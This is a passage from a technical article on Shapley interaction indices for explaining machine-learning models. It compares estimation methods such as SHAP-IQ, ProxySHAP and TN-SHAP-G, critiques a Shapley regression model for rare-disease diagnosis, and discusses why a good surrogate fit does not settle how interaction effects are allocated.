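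Fumagalli and colleagues came closer to separating the two factors when they tested SHAP-IQ. For each index, they compared SHAP-IQ with that index's usual method, so both methods estimated the same values. They explained the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for 50 film reviews of 14 words each, and those of an image classifier for 50 photographs, each divided into 14 regions. In a third test, they used artificial models with 30 inputs, for which they could calculate the exact interactions.

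SHAP-IQ was more accurate than random orderings for both the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, so the high counts for these two indices in the table above are largely due to the random orderings. For Faith-Shap, regression beat SHAP-IQ on the film reviews. On the artificial models, SHAP-IQ beat every other method, including regression. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere.

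Fumagalli and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would find an explicit regression for the Shapley interaction index. Their later KernelSHAP-IQ uses one for pairs, so analysts no longer have to choose Faith-Shap to get the efficiency of regression.

SHAP-IQ's main illustration uses the "never forgot" review again, this time with DistilBERT and scores up to order 3. One score is +1.993, although the model's whole output for the review is +0.990. Positive and negative scores of this size largely cancel, so one score alone is a poor guide to how much the prediction depends on the words involved.

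### Surrogates that replace the model

Several newer methods run the model on a sample of subsets, train a second model to imitate its outputs, and calculate the interactions of the imitation. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, present such a method, ProxySHAP. Its usual surrogate is an ensemble of decision trees, because trees give up their interactions easily. Suppose a branch ends in a prediction of $c$ and applies only when input 1 is present and input 2 is absent. It contributes

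$$c\,z_1(1 - z_2) = c\,z_1 - c\,z_1z_2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a present input and 0 for an absent one. The branch adds $c$ to the Möbius term of input 1 and $-c$ to that of the pair. Summing over all branches yields the exact interactions of the surrogate $\hat v$.

Linearity then allows a correction for the surrogate's mistakes:

$$I_S(v) = I_S(\hat v) + I_S(v - \hat v).$$

ProxySHAP can estimate the second part from the runs it already has, using SHAP-IQ's sampling formula. This correction removes bias but adds noise. For interactions of order $k \ge 2$ among $n$ inputs, Thies and colleagues prove a variance bound that scales as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. With 60 inputs, $n^{k-1}$ is 60 for pairs and 3,600 for trios. In their tests, the correction improved pair scores in small models but made some scores worse in larger models or at higher orders. They recommend it mainly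 for fewer than 30 inputs.

Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, Thies and colleagues report lower errors for ProxySHAP than for KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, often by several orders of magnitude. ProxySPEX had been the most accurate method for small numbers of runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. ProxySPEX is the successor to SPEX, a method that looks for a small number of interactions among the many inputs of a language model. Like ProxySHAP, it trains trees as a surrogate, but it extracts interactions through Fourier coefficients, which can require computation that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees. Thies and colleagues ran all their experiments with the software package *shapiq*, which collects these estimators. They concede that many of their tabular tests explain a model made of trees, which may favor a surrogate of the same kind, though ProxySHAP kept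 its advantage on neural networks.

They also tested usefulness more directly on CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They explained 200 pairs of pictures and captions, each with about 60 to 72 inputs, then added or removed inputs in the order the explanation suggested. With a good explanation, the score should rise quickly as the top inputs are added and fall quickly as they are removed. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the original regression method for the same number of runs, and the correction took about ten times as long without improving the result. All the methods estimated interactions, so the test compares ways of estimating them and does not show whether interactions are more useful than single shares.

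A surrogate can also take its structure from the input. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules, with atoms as the inputs. It trains a tensor network, a set of small linked tables of numbers, with one table per atom and one link per chemical bond. The links limit how much distant atoms can interact, so training needs fewer runs. The method suits models whose interactions are mostly local.

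On molecules small enough for exact calculation, Heidari and Rabusseau compared the estimated and exact lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. On the Mutagenicity benchmark, the average was 0.993 for shares (standard deviation 0.012) and 0.969 for pairs (standard deviation 0.071). The pair estimates were therefore less accurate, and their accuracy varied much more between molecules. Cosine similarity ignores scale. A surrogate that halved every pair score would still get 1, so the measure cannot confirm the size of an interaction budget.

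Training the surrogate also takes time. In one comparison on 20 molecules, the surrogate took 198 seconds for a single round of explanations, while an exact method designed for graph networks took 12. For 50 rounds on the same molecules, the surrogate was faster, taking 301 seconds while the exact method took 579. With a shorter training setting, the two methods took equal time at about five rounds.

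### A diagnostic model with pair terms

Researchers can train a model that contains only main effects and pairwise interactions instead of explaining a complex model afterwards. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) does this for APDS, a genetic immune disorder that affects an estimated one or two people per million. Doctors often recognize it late because its symptoms vary and overlap with those of other disorders.

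Their method, Shapley regression, extends logistic regression by adding a coefficient for each pair of symptoms. If every symptom $x_i$ is either 0 or 1, their definition makes the log-odds of the disease equal to

$$\beta + \sum_i I_i\, x_i - \frac12 \sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\, |x_i - x_j|.$$

The coefficients are Shapley interaction indices, so $I_i$ is input $i$'s share and $I_{ij}$ is the score for the pair $i, j$. Since the model has no interactions among three or more inputs on the log-odds scale, $I_{ij}$ is also the pair's Möbius term, and all the Shapley-based indices give each pair the same score.

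Alsaidi and colleagues call $I_i$ the independent contribution of a symptom and compare it to an ordinary logistic coefficient. The formula shows that this is wrong for any symptom whose pair scores do not sum to zero. Suppose two symptoms have no effect alone but together raise the log-odds by 2. Then $I_1 = I_2 = 1$ and $I_{12} = 2$. A patient with only the first symptom gets $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 0$, yet the model's table of main effects lists a contribution of 1. Although the study separates the interactions during training, its main effects still include them, so a doctor has to subtract half the sum of a symptom's pair scores to find what that symptom does by itself.

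Alsaidi and colleagues concluded from tests on eight public medical datasets that pairs with a ridge penalty, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero, best balanced accuracy and resistance to noise. They then applied the method to 222 patients and reported that it accurately distinguished people with APDS from matched controls. It confirmed symptoms that doctors already associate with the disorder, and clinical experts reviewed the pairs. Confirming known symptoms is reassuring about the model but does not show that the interactions changed a conclusion.

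A cohort of this size also makes the pair scores harder to interpret. Thirty symptoms would require 465 coefficients, more than twice the number of patients. If two symptoms always occur together in the data, $|x_i - x_j|$ is zero for every patient, so the data contain no information about $I_{ij}$ and the penalty sets it to zero. A score of zero may therefore mean that two symptoms do not interact, or that no patient had one without the other.

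### Why a good fit does not settle the allocation

Studies of surrogates often judge an explanation by $R^2$, the proportion of variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Heidari and Rabusseau found that $R^2$ tracked the accuracy of their shares and pair scores during training, but they warn that higher-order scores can be inaccurate even when $R^2$ is high.

A model with ten inputs shows how far apart fit and interactions can be. Let each input move from 0 to 1 in

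$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10} + x_1x_2,$$

and include each input with probability one half. The best additive surrogate has slopes of 1.5 for inputs 1 and 2 and slopes of 1 for the others. Its error is $(z_1 - \tfrac12)(z_2 - \tfrac12)$ on each subset, with a variance of 0.0625, while the model's outputs have a variance of 3.19. The surrogate therefore has an $R^2$ of 0.98. Its slopes equal the Shapley shares exactly, but it contains no interaction between inputs 1 and 2, although their joint effect is as large as the solo effect of either.

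Controlling the error more strictly helps, but less for interactions than for shares. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if a surrogate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on every subset, its shares are wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$ and its Shapley interaction scores for sets of size $k$ by at most $2^k\varepsilon$. For a pair, the bound is $4\varepsilon$ because the discrete derivative combines four outputs, and in the worst case their errors add up.

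Even a perfect surrogate would not settle how to divide an interaction effect among the inputs, just as knowing all four outputs did not settle it in the first two-input example. The estimation studies above take an index as given and test how closely an algorithm approximates it. An algorithm with low error computes the index accurately, but the index may still be a poor answer to the reader's question.

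A gain in fit over single shares is more informative. For example, Xu and colleagues' grouped inputs predicted new outputs better than SHAP did. Such a gain shows that interactions carry information that the shares omit, but not which inputs should get credit for them. The fit also depends on the artificial cases that the analyst creates by masking inputs. If the baseline poorly represents an input's absence, a surrogate can reproduce the wrong value function very accurately.

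### Rank changes, residuals and readers

The experiments above report errors, fits and selected examples. They do not count how often the most important input changes when interactions get their own numbers, so they do not show how common the reversals in the small formulas are in practice. Order-2 reports that satisfy the four axioms also determine the shares, so a researcher could compare the two rankings and count the changes without running the model again.

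In 2021, Kumar and colleagues proposed a related diagnostic, the Shapley residual, which indicates when an input's share hides interactions. For each input, the method lists the change in output when that input is added in every possible context, and enters zero whenever a different input is added. It then finds the value function whose own changes are closest to this list by least squares. That function's total change is the input's Shapley share, and the residual is the difference between the list and the function's changes. If an input adds the same amount in every context, its residual is zero.

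With two inputs and a joint term of $m$, least squares gives each input a residual of size $|m|/2$. For $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where both shares are 0, each residual is 1, which indicates that the zeros result from cancellation. But the residual's size does not depend on the sign of $m$. The product $x_1x_2$, which requires both inputs, and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which requires only one, have the same shares and residuals of the same size. A pair score distinguishes them because it is +1 for the product and −1 for the other function.

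The error measures above cannot show whether people draw better conclusions from an order-2 report. Neither can Lundberg and colleagues' survey, because participants could not assign points to the pair. The experts in the APDS study judged interactions the model had already found, which tests whether the pairs look plausible, not whether they improve a diagnosis. A more direct experiment would give one group the shares and another group the main effects and pairs for the same prediction. Both groups would say how the output changes when one input returns to its reference value, and the researchers could check the answers by running the model.
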